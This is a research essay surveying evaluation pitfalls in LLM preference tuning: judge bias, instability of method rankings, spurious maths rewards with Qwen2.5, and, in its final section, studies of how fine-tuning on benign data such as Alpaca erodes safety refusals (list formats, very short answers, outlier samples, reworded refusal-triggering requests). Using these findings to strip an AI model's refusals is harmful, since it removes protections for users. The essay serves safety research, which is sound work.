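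In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on the judges' own output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They then used SFT to train separate copies of the base models Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. These copies, the students, competed in pairs on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with the three models that had written the training answers as judges.

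To measure the bias, Li and colleagues defined a preference leakage score for two students $i$ and $j$:

$$\mathrm{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-M_i}{M_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-M_j}{M_j}\right)$$

Here $W_{ii}$ is student $i$'s win rate when the judge is its own teacher, the model that wrote its training answers. $M_i$ is the average of that win rate and student $i$'s win rate when the other student's teacher is the judge. $W_{jj}$ and $M_j$ are the same for student $j$. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. If one student is better and both judges give it the same win rate, the score is zero.

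The effect can be large, but it depends on the teachers. For Mistral students, the average score was 23.6% when the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% when they were LLaMA and Gemini, and −0.1% when they were GPT-4o and LLaMA. Qwen students showed the same pattern, with scores of 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. GPT-4o and LLaMA may have judged answers similarly enough that neither gave its own student much of an advantage.

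Li and colleagues then varied the experiment with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| How the student learned, and who judged | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| SFT, judged by the teacher | 23.6% |
| SFT, judged by another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| SFT, judged by an older series from the same company | 2.8% |
| DPO on the teacher's preferences, judged by the teacher | 5.2% |
| No training, only examples in the prompt, judged by the teacher | −2.7% |

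The DPO experiment is closest to how researchers use UltraFeedback. Li and colleagues first trained the student models on answers written by people. They then took two existing UltraFeedback answers to each prompt, had GPT-4o or Gemini pick the better one, and trained the students on those preferences. The students learned from the teacher model's choices but did not directly imitate its writing, which may be why the score was so much lower than with SFT.

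A score of 5.2% is large enough to matter. At an average win rate of 50%, it corresponds to win rates of 52.6% from the teacher and 47.4% from the other judge. But the score comes from a single pair of teachers and would probably change with others. It may also be too high for UltraFeedback, because many researchers now use a newer judge than the 2023 version of GPT-4 that supplied the labels. In the SFT experiments, using a different model from the same company reduced the bias considerably.

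SFT can add its own bias before preference tuning begins. Tunstall and colleagues first trained Zephyr on UltraChat, a set of conversations written by GPT-3.5-turbo, another OpenAI model. Li and colleagues mixed a teacher's answers with other material and found that the leakage score rose with the teacher's share. They found no threshold below which the problem disappeared.

Judges seem to respond more to style than to recognising their students. The judges did little better than guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers. The answers did contain recognisable traces of their teachers, since a small classifier trained for the task picked the right student out of three 82.4% of the time. In another experiment, a separate model rewrote the answers to remove their style, which cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Judges showed the least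 bias on maths questions, which have definite answers.

These scores compare one model judge with another, so they don't show which is closer to human judgement. To test GPT-4 against human judgement, Li and colleagues used human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4-related output, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4 sometimes preferred this answer when people had preferred the other, and its rate of this mistake was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of the opposite one. Telling GPT-4 to avoid the bias did not help, but adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

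If two training methods use the same UltraFeedback pairs and the same judge, some of this bias will be common to both. But a method that follows GPT-4's labels more closely may pick up more of this bias. A method that ignores doubtful labels could produce answers people like better and still lose when GPT-4 judges them. In that case, the bias would favor one method over the other, and using more test questions would not remove it.

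A judge from another company is a useful check, but it can share some of GPT-4's preferences. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 3 and people judge the same 266 comparisons involving their own models. GPT-4 gave these models an average win rate of 67.3%, Claude 3 gave them 76.1%, and people gave them 64.3%. The averages for GPT-4 and people are close only because larger differences cancel out. People gave the models a win rate 11 points higher than GPT-4 did on one set of questions and almost 15 points lower on another.

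## Whether rankings of training methods hold on other data

Since 2023, researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to DPO, and a paper that introduces one usually shows it beating DPO. A comparison on one dataset can't show whether the new method is better in general or only suits that dataset. Several groups have since run such comparisons on other data. Some overall rankings held up, but a method's lead in a particular skill and the settings that made it work often did not.

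### How SimPO, KTO and PPO differ from DPO

*SimPO* changes the DPO loss to

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\underset{D}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|w|}\log \pi(w) - \frac{\beta}{|l|}\log \pi(l) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|w|$ and $|l|$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers in tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer must outscore the rejected one. The formula no longer includes the reference model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for pairs of answers. Classic RLHF usually uses PPO, a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017.

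| Method | Difference from DPO | Data behind the original evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model | UltraFeedback's pairs in two set-ups, and its prompts with new answers in two others |
| KTO | Learns from single answers marked good or bad | HH-RLHF combined with two other datasets, OpenAssistant and SHP, in the first experiments |
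| PPO | Trains a reward model, which scores new answers that the language model writes during training | Simulated robots and Atari games |

The SimPO paper reported leads over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, and stressed that the advantage was consistent across training set-ups. The four main set-ups varied the model and the source of the answers, but all used UltraFeedback's prompts. The results are therefore better evidence that the advantage holds across models than that it holds on other data.

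Part of SimPO's advantage over DPO could depend on how answer lengths vary in the training set, which is a reason to compare the two methods on other data. If the chosen and rejected answers are equally long, dividing by length only rescales $\beta$, but it matters more when their lengths differ. This possibility is easy to overlook. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) ask "Why does SimPO outperform DPO despite apparent simplicity?", as though the advantage were a settled fact about the two methods.

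Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, but they concluded that no loss function of this kind is best in every setting.

### PPO and DPO on five datasets

Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 preference datasets, then compared DPO with PPO on five of them, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. They reported improvements of up to 8% from better data and up to 2.5% from using PPO instead of DPO.

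Those two figures have different baselines. The 8% is a gain over the model before preference tuning, on instruction-following and truthfulness, while the 2.5% is a gain over DPO in maths. Comparing overall averages is fairer and leads to the same conclusion. Under DPO, the averages for the five datasets ranged from 54.7 to 61.0, a spread of 6.3 points. Switching from DPO to PPO on the same data added 0.1 to 1.2 points.

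The table shows PPO's lead over DPO in points, calculated from their scores. The overall average also covers factual knowledge and instruction-following.

| Training data | Overall | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on a question site) | +0.6 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by chatbot users) | +1.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
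| HH-RLHF | +0.1 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | +0.3 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |

PPO scored higher than DPO overall with each of the five datasets. If the datasets are treated as a sample of those the researchers could have used, as Clark recommended for words, PPO's average lead is 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 1.3. PPO is therefore probably slightly better than DPO for this model, though the difference on HH-RLHF alone was too small to notice.

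A group that used only UltraFeedback would have reported that PPO makes models more truthful, but results on the other four datasets suggest the opposite. Contamination can't explain the exception, because Ivison and colleagues used a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts. Any one of these results may be due to chance in training, but chance is a less likely explanation for four datasets that agree.

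The exception also depends on the model. In a repeat of the UltraFeedback comparison with Llama 3 8B and a reward model of the same size, PPO again led overall, by 64.9 to 64.1, but now trailed on truthfulness, by 69.6 to 71.4.

### What happens when every method gets its own settings

A new method can score higher than the methods it is compared with because its inventors tuned it more carefully. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tried to remove this advantage. They used the same two stages of training for eight methods, including DPO and SimPO, and searched at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each.

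On a task of summarising Reddit posts, seven of the eight tuned methods beat the reference summaries 90–93% of the time, and the eighth beat them 87% of the time. SimPO won 91.6% and DPO 91.2%, a difference far too small to detect with 500 test posts. The methods differed more clearly on UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter model. Four pairwise methods, whose losses depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores, won 19.0–21.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard. Four pointwise methods, which push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately, won 13.5–17.3%. SimPO was again ahead of DPO, by 21.5% to 19.0%, but the margins of error overlapped.

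Eight methods can form two groups of four in 70 ways, and the actual grouping gave the largest possible gap, which would happen by chance with a probability of 1 in 70, or 0.014. Because this calculation shuffles the methods but keeps UltraFeedback fixed, it doesn't measure how often the gap would appear on other preference data. Gorbatovski and colleagues did find the same split with Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, and on maths problems the pairwise methods matched or beat the pointwise ones.

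They attribute the pattern to how difficult the data is for the model. Pointwise methods keep adjusting the scores of pairs that the model already ranks correctly, which uses up capacity. On an easy task the model has capacity to spare, and on a very hard one neither kind of method does well, so only tasks of intermediate difficulty show a difference between them. If this is right, a ranking of methods should change with the dataset. But they ran the summarisation task only on a model with 3 billion parameters, and a model of that size showed little difference on UltraFeedback either, so the smaller gap on summaries could be due to the model rather than the data.

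Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, used a different kind of data: pairs of answers that the models themselves had written to the school maths problems in GSM8K. In 100 runs on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, none of 19 alternatives significantly beat DPO. One alternative, ORPO, finished 4.1 points ahead but did not meet the significance threshold, which was strict because some of the 19 comparisons would otherwise look significant by luck. The experiment therefore does not show that the methods are equal.

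SimPO scored 11.5 points lower than DPO in these runs. But among methods that train on a fixed dataset, it ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8% and DPO scored 83.9%. That 1.9-point lead is only about 1.4 standard errors on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

SimPO may have done badly on maths at small sizes because $\beta$ was poorly set for it. Li gives one value for the main runs, 0.1, whereas the SimPO paper recommends 2.0 to 2.5. $\beta$ has a different role in the two losses, since SimPO applies it to an average per token. The experiment is good evidence that SimPO's advantage on UltraFeedback doesn't automatically carry over to maths, but weaker evidence about which part of the set-up removed it.

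Settings don't carry over well between datasets even for a single method. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained five sizes of Qwen3 with DPO on two preference datasets, Dolci and UltraFeedback. On each they tried the same nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. They measured the cost of choosing combination $i$ as

$$\text{regret}_i = \frac{Z_{\max} - Z_i}{Z_{\max} - Z_{\min}}$$

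where $Z_i$ is its average standardised score on 11 benchmarks, and $Z_{\max}$ and $Z_{\min}$ are the best and worst scores among the nine. Regret is 0 for the best choice and 1 for the worst. They took the best combination on Dolci and looked up its regret on UltraFeedback:

| Model size (parameters) | Regret on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.25 |
| 4 billion | 0.67 |
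| 8 billion | 1.00 |
| 14 billion | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best of the nine settings on one dataset was the worst on the other. In a larger search on Dolci with the 4-billion-parameter model, the best setting would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons, and the worst settings left the model worse than it was before training.

This result comes from one pair of datasets and one family of models, with a single training run per setting, so nobody knows how common such reversals are. Still, it makes failed replications harder to interpret. If a method tuned on UltraFeedback loses its advantage on another dataset with the same settings, the method may be no better in general, or it may only need new settings. Ivison and colleagues chose their settings in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, which may have put their other three datasets at a slight disadvantage.

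### Whether datasets keep their order

Djuhera and colleagues made the reverse comparison, keeping the method fixed and changing the data. They trained two models with DPO on five datasets under identical settings and averaged the results over 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO dataset | 52.09 | 58.52 |
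| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |

The five datasets rank in almost the same order for both models. Only the last two change places, so nine of the ten possible pairs keep their order.

Scores on individual benchmarks changed more than the averages. Training on Code-Preference-Pairs cut Llama's score on ARC's science questions from 55.0% to 45.1% but left Qwen's almost unchanged at about 59%. It also raised Llama's TruthfulQA score by 9.3 points and Qwen's by 0.5. A paper about the side effects of training on code would reach different conclusions depending on which model it used. Given what Mahadik and colleagues found, identical settings may also favor some datasets over others, which could account for some of the differences between datasets.

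Changing only the labels can matter as much as changing the method. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label answers to the same prompts in six ways, then trained on each set of labels with DPO. The average score on five benchmarks ranged from 40.3 to 43.5. Scoring one answer at a time worked best, and comparing two side by side with detailed guidelines worked worst. This seems to conflict with *UltraFeedback*, which suggests that GPT-4 gives better ratings when it reads all the answers together. Both results may be right, since the labelling models and instructions differed, but neither looks like a general rule about preference data.

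The answers in a dataset can also suit one model and not another. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared UltraFeedback's answers with answers that the model in training had written to the same prompts. They used one reward model, PairRM, to label both sets, so that a difference in labelling standards could not explain the result. These are the changes in win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after one round of DPO, in points:

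| Starting model | UltraFeedback's answers | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own answers as from UltraFeedback's, whereas Zephyr gained less than half as much. Sun and colleagues think that a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and later needs good ones to refine its behaviour. Zephyr's second round of training fits this idea. After a first round on UltraFeedback's answers, Zephyr gained 3.0 points from a second round on them, but 12.5 from a second round on its own. Phi-2's changes are too small to support a firm conclusion.

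### Random rewards and Qwen2.5

The best-known case of a finding that depended on a shared resource comes from reinforcement learning in mathematics, where the resource was a family of models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. These models are strong at maths and free to download, and many groups worked with them in 2025. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Random rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 test by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers helped almost as much. The same rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

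Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen's tendency to reason by writing computer code. Its answers tend to be correct more often when it does this, and training made it write code more often regardless of the reward. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, pointed to contamination, which could also explain part of the gain. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest word for word more than half of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B rarely could. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen, only training with correct rewards steadily improved performance.

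Before these tests, a rise in Qwen's maths score under a new reward looked like evidence that the reward worked. Many papers reporting such rises would have agreed with one another for a reason that had little to do with their methods. The case shows that such an error can spread through an active field, and that researchers can expose it fairly quickly by changing the component their studies share.

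The false finding with Qwen does not show that Alpaca, HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback have produced one of similar size. It came from what Qwen had learned before post-training and from the overlap with a test, and a new preference dataset would not have revealed it. The warning sign was also unusually clear, since nobody expects random rewards to teach mathematics, whereas a preference dataset that slightly favours one method over another gives no such sign.

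### The case for stable rankings

The strongest evidence against worrying about shared data comes from image recognition. Researchers had compared models on the same ImageNet test images for a decade, and many suspected that the field had adapted to those particular images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested models on new images, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11–14 percentage points, but the order of the models stayed nearly the same, so comparisons on the shared test had mostly picked out better models. Improvements on the old images went with slightly larger improvements on the new ones.

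This pattern may not hold for preference data. Recht and colleagues changed the test but kept the same models, whereas changing the training data produces new ones. Harder test images mostly affect all models alike, but a change in training data can easily affect some methods more than others, as flipping labels did in the experiments. A flaw in UltraFeedback could therefore change the rankings, not just lower everyone's scores.

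A small change in the data also rarely reverses the order of two models that are ten points apart, and the ImageNet models covered a wide range of accuracy. Preference-tuning papers often compare methods that differ by only two or three points. The researchers also made the new ImageNet images as similar to the old ones as they could, whereas moving from UltraFeedback to HH-RLHF changes the prompts, the answers and the judges at once. A closer parallel would be to build a second UltraFeedback from new prompts, using the original procedure, and train the same methods on both. Rankings might well hold across those two datasets and still change on HH-RLHF.

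### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Researchers can check how far a conclusion depends on any one dataset by running the comparison on several and then recalculating the average without each in turn. If $d_k$ is one method's lead on dataset $k$, and $\bar d$ is its average lead over all $K$ datasets, the average without dataset $k$ is

$$\bar d_{-k} = \frac{K\bar d - d_k}{K-1}$$

The five datasets of Ivison and colleagues give these results for PPO's lead over DPO:

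| Skill | All five datasets | Lowest average with one left out | Highest average with one left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.7 | +0.6 (without UltraFeedback or Chatbot Arena) | +0.8 (without HH-RLHF) |
| Coding | +2.9 | +2.0 (without Nectar) | +3.5 (without Chatbot Arena) |
| Reasoning | +1.3 | +0.3 (without Nectar) | +1.9 (without Chatbot Arena) |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | −3.7 (without UltraFeedback) | −1.1 (without Nectar) |
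| Safety | +2.3 | −0.2 (without Chatbot Arena) | +3.0 (without Nectar) |

PPO's advantage over DPO in coding is robust, and its advantage in reasoning comes mostly from Nectar. Ivison and colleagues list safety among the skills that PPO improves most, but that lead disappears without Chatbot Arena, whose voters seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on their votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. PPO therefore did less damage on data that rewarded unsafe answers, but this doesn't show that it improves safety in general.

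Leaving out one dataset at a time won't reveal a flaw that the datasets share. Researchers should therefore leave out related datasets together, such as all those with labels from GPT-4 or all those that reuse Anthropic's conversations.

The recalculation costs nothing, so the only expense is training every method on every dataset with suitable settings. Comparing two methods on five datasets, with nine settings each, takes 90 runs. Repeating the best setting for each method and dataset with two more random seeds adds 20 runs. Li completed about 240 runs in about 235 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, mostly with small models and short training. At that rate, the 110 runs would take about 110 hours and cost about $330, assuming a price of $3 an hour.

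Larger models cost far more. Mahadik and colleagues used 11,849 H100 hours for all their experiments, which would cost about 36,000 dollars at the same price. More than a quarter of that time went to evaluation. They also found that after about 30% of training, the ranking of settings already resembled the final one, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90 on Dolci. Stopping the 90 tuning runs at that point and running only the ten winners in full, with three seeds each, would reduce the whole test from 110 full runs to the equivalent of 57.

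A study that trains on a mixture of datasets can't use this arithmetic, because leaving out a dataset means training a new model. With two methods, five datasets and three seeds, leaving out each dataset in turn takes 30 more runs, before any tuning.

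## Alpaca as the harmless control in fine-tuning experiments

Companies train their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Many studies have found that a model refuses less often after further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, which is often Alpaca. If something peculiar to Alpaca weakens refusals, researchers could mistake its effect for an effect of fine-tuning in general.

### The original experiment

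Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-2-7B-Chat and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. After training on just ten harmful requests with harmful answers, GPT-3.5 complied fully with 89% of harmful test requests. They then tried three datasets that a well-meaning user might choose: Alpaca, Dolly, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about images. They trained each model for one pass through the data.

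The test consisted of 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). These are the shares of answers that scored 5:

| Training data | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
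| Dolly | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict, citing Bai and colleagues' work on HH-RLHF for the second possibility. They described Alpaca as a "surrogate" for harmless data in general. But fine-tuning on Alpaca also made GPT-3.5 worse at ordinary tasks, lowering its MT-Bench score from 8.00 to 6.68 out of 10. They had expected some loss, because the original model had been trained on good instruction data and human feedback.

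They also found that a higher learning rate, which makes each update larger, and smaller batches, which base each update on fewer records, generally did more damage to safety. More passes through the data did not necessarily do more damage. The Llama results in the table come from Meta's recommended settings, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00002.

### Four results for one model and one dataset

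Later groups also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the full Alpaca dataset. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) did so in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, and Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. Their results fall into two pairs that used the same kind of test:

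| Study | Test | Result after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-4's average score on 330 requests | 1.79 out of 5 |
| Guan and colleagues | GPT-4's average score on the same requests | 1.38 out of 5 |
| He and colleagues | Answers without a refusal phrase on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests | 43.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answers without a refusal phrase on AdvBench | 18.5% |

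The score of Qi and colleagues' model rose by 0.74, from 1.05. Guan and colleagues' model started at 1.18 and rose by only 0.20, little more than the variation they report for each score. The two AdvBench results differ by 25 percentage points. Results also depend on how the answers are judged. GPT-3.5 rated 34.6% of the answers from He and colleagues' model as fully harmful, nine points below the share without a refusal phrase.

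Chance alone can also change such scores. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama 3.2 model and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the models on 440 harmful requests. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another, a difference of about 40 requests.

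Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model several times with some randomness in its answers, more so for fine-tuned models than for the originals. The randomness raised the Llama model's average compliance but made no clear difference for Mistral.

Compliance was still substantially higher after fine-tuning in every combination of model and dataset, so the direction of the effect was more reliable than its size. It is unclear how much safety training the models had before fine-tuning, because the paper describes them as instruction-tuned but links to the versions without instruction tuning.

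This variation makes it difficult to choose between explanations. If compliance falls by five or ten points when one feature of the training is changed, the change may have caused the drop, or the drop may be due to the random seed.

### Lists, maths and very short answers

He and colleagues looked for the cause in the data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on just 100 Alpaca records at a time and averaged five runs. GPT-3.5 rated this share of the AdvBench answers as fully harmful:

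| 100 training records | Fully harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Random Alpaca records | 13.0% |
| Alpaca records asking for lists | 39.4% |
| Alpaca maths problems | 56.3% |
| Random Alpaca records with the answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Random problems from GSM8K, a school maths dataset | 41.0% |

The rewritten answers are the best evidence that format matters, because their content stayed the same. He et al. suggest that whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its response. A model that has learned to begin with "1." may be less likely to begin with "I'm sorry".

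The GSM8K result shows that fine-tuning on maths can weaken refusals without Alpaca, although it varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points. Format doesn't explain everything either, since the full Dolly dataset led to more fully harmful answers than the full Alpaca dataset (44.8% compared with 34.6%).

Guan and colleagues argue that a small number of unusual records cause most of the damage to a model's safety. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 such records raised its average harmfulness score from 1.18 to 3.47 when the records came from Alpaca, and to 3.71 when they came from Dolly. Random sets of 100 records left the score close to 1.18. They report that unusual records also made other models less safe, seven in all, so the pattern isn't limited to Alpaca or Llama 2.

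Many of the records that first stood out had very short answers. When Guan and colleagues trained on answers of fewer than four tokens, the model became much more willing to answer harmful requests, but its replies were too short to be very useful. This could matter for Alpaca, whose answers tend to be short. Length can't fully explain the damage, since a second set of unusual records with longer answers did even more.

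### Training settings

Kim and colleagues attribute much of the damage to poor training settings. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes, and compared the best combination with ordinary fine-tuning. Better settings reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance on AdvBench from 18.5% to 8.1% with Alpaca, and from 16.0% to 4.6% with Dolly. With Dolly, compliance also fell from 63.5% to 13.3% in a small Qwen model and from 49.0% to 18.3% in a small Phi model. The explanation therefore also holds for a dataset other than Alpaca and for several model families.

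But on WildJailbreak, a set of requests worded to get around safeguards, the Llama model trained on Dolly still complied 48.9% of the time with the best settings, down from 57.5%. Its score on harmless prompts also fell, from 80.5 to 74.8. Qi and colleagues saw compliance reach 16.1% even with the recommended settings, so an obviously careless choice of settings does not explain their result.

Kim and colleagues had more success with a method that keeps a running average of the model's weights during training, which holds the model closer to its starting point. Compliance was 3.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 2.7% after Dolly. The model trained on Alpaca also scored higher on MT-Bench than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. Much of the damage therefore seems avoidable without changing the data.

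The same paper contains the clearest exception to the general claim. Orca is an instruction dataset built from GPT-4's detailed explanations. Training on 15,000 Orca records produced no unsafe answers on the same test, and training on 50,000 produced one in 520 (0.19%). MT-Bench scores were as good, or nearly as good, as after training on Alpaca. If Kim and colleagues had used only Orca as their ordinary data, they would not have found a safety problem.

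### Similarity to the safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose that refusals are most fragile when the fine-tuning data resembles the data used to train the model to refuse. Because companies rarely publish their safety data, the researchers built their own safety-trained models from the base versions of Llama 2. They chose safety examples that were most similar to the later fine-tuning data, least similar to it, or randomly selected. They then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries.

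These are the shares of unsafe answers after fine-tuning for models that had learned from 5,000 safety examples:

| Model | Later data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The paper's headline difference of up to 10.33 points comes from the last row. But the 13B models already differed before this fine-tuning, with average rates of 16.7% for the most similar safety data and 10.3% for the least similar. Fine-tuning on SAMSum therefore added about 64 points for the most similar data and 60 for the least similar. The 7B models all started at about 7%, and their results differed by five points or less depending on similarity.

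The least similar safety data did best in every row, and again in a repeat with 1,000 safety examples. For SAMSum, random safety data also did better than the most similar data each time, as predicted, but for Alpaca it did worse in three of four comparisons. Similarity may have a small effect, but the experiment is much stronger evidence that SAMSum weakens refusals. With the 13B model, SAMSum did far more damage than Alpaca.

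Orca also fits this explanation poorly. Of the three datasets Kim and colleagues tested, it was the most similar to a set of safety examples, yet it did almost no harm. But they used a different similarity measure and different safety data, and all three similarity scores were close to zero.

### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, propose another mechanism. Some harmless requests sound dangerous, and a cautious model refuses them. Training the model to answer these requests teaches it to replace refusals with answers, and it may then do the same for requests that really are harmful.

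To test the idea, they reworded harmless requests from Alpaca-Cleaned, a corrected version of Alpaca, so that models were more likely to refuse them. They left the answers unchanged. Four versions of the same 100 records allowed a controlled comparison in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Requests the model refused before training | Harmfulness score on AdvBench after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
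| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

In a comparison using one random seed, the model's answers became more harmful the more often it had initially refused the requests. A larger test found the same kind of damage in two Llama 3 models and Qwen3-4B. What the model learned mostly failed to carry over when a simple surface cue marked the altered requests, presumably because the model could learn to ignore the cue without becoming less cautious.

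All the training data in these tests came from Alpaca-Cleaned, so the tests don't show whether the mechanism works with requests from other sources. The mechanism also doesn't easily explain why plain Alpaca would weaken refusals, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only about 3% of a sample of ordinary Alpaca-Cleaned requests and so had few refusals to unlearn.

Training on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca-Cleaned records left the three models with AdvBench scores of 1.00 to 1.13 out of 5, close to where they started. This seems to contradict Qi and colleagues, but possible reasons for the difference are that the models were newer, the dataset was much smaller, and it had already been cleaned.

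### What is wrong with Alpaca

The documentation of Alpaca-Cleaned lists the faults its maintainers found in the original. Some records have empty answers, or run several instructions together. Others contain instructions to read a web page or create an image, with answers written as if the model had done so. The maintainers estimate about 80% of the maths problems have wrong answers. In *AlpaGasus* (2023), Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the records for accuracy, and kept only about 9,000 of the 52,000.

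These faults could affect a study of refusals in different ways:

| Fault | Possible effect on a study of refusals |
|---|---|
| Empty or very short answers | Could change how the model begins its replies. A test that looks for refusal phrases also counts an empty reply as unsafe. |
| Answers that pretend to have read a page or made an image | Could teach the model to answer where it would otherwise say that it can't. |
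| Wrong answers to maths problems | Could add to the damage, though GSM8K weakened refusals as well. |
| Merged instructions | Probably little, since nothing links them to refusals in particular. |
| Unsafe requests or answers | Could teach harmful compliance directly. |

The pretended answers resemble the mechanism that Wang, Hu and colleagues describe. A current chatbot would normally reply that it can't open a link, but the original Alpaca data trains it to act as if it had. Cleaning removes many such records, which might be one reason Alpaca-Cleaned did so little damage. Training the same model on equal amounts of the original and cleaned data, with several seeds, would test this directly.

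Wang, Hu and colleagues ran their Alpaca-Cleaned data through Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful text, and it flagged 0.6% of records. At that rate, a dataset of 52,000 records would have about 300 flagged. Some of these may be harmless. A record counted if Llama Guard flagged either the request or the answer, so a dangerous request followed by a refusal would count too.

Researchers usually try to remove safety-related records before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues released copies of Alpaca and Dolly without safety-related requests, and Fraser and colleagues reused those copies. Guan and colleagues filtered their data in a similar way, as did He and colleagues, who also removed answers that looked like refusals.

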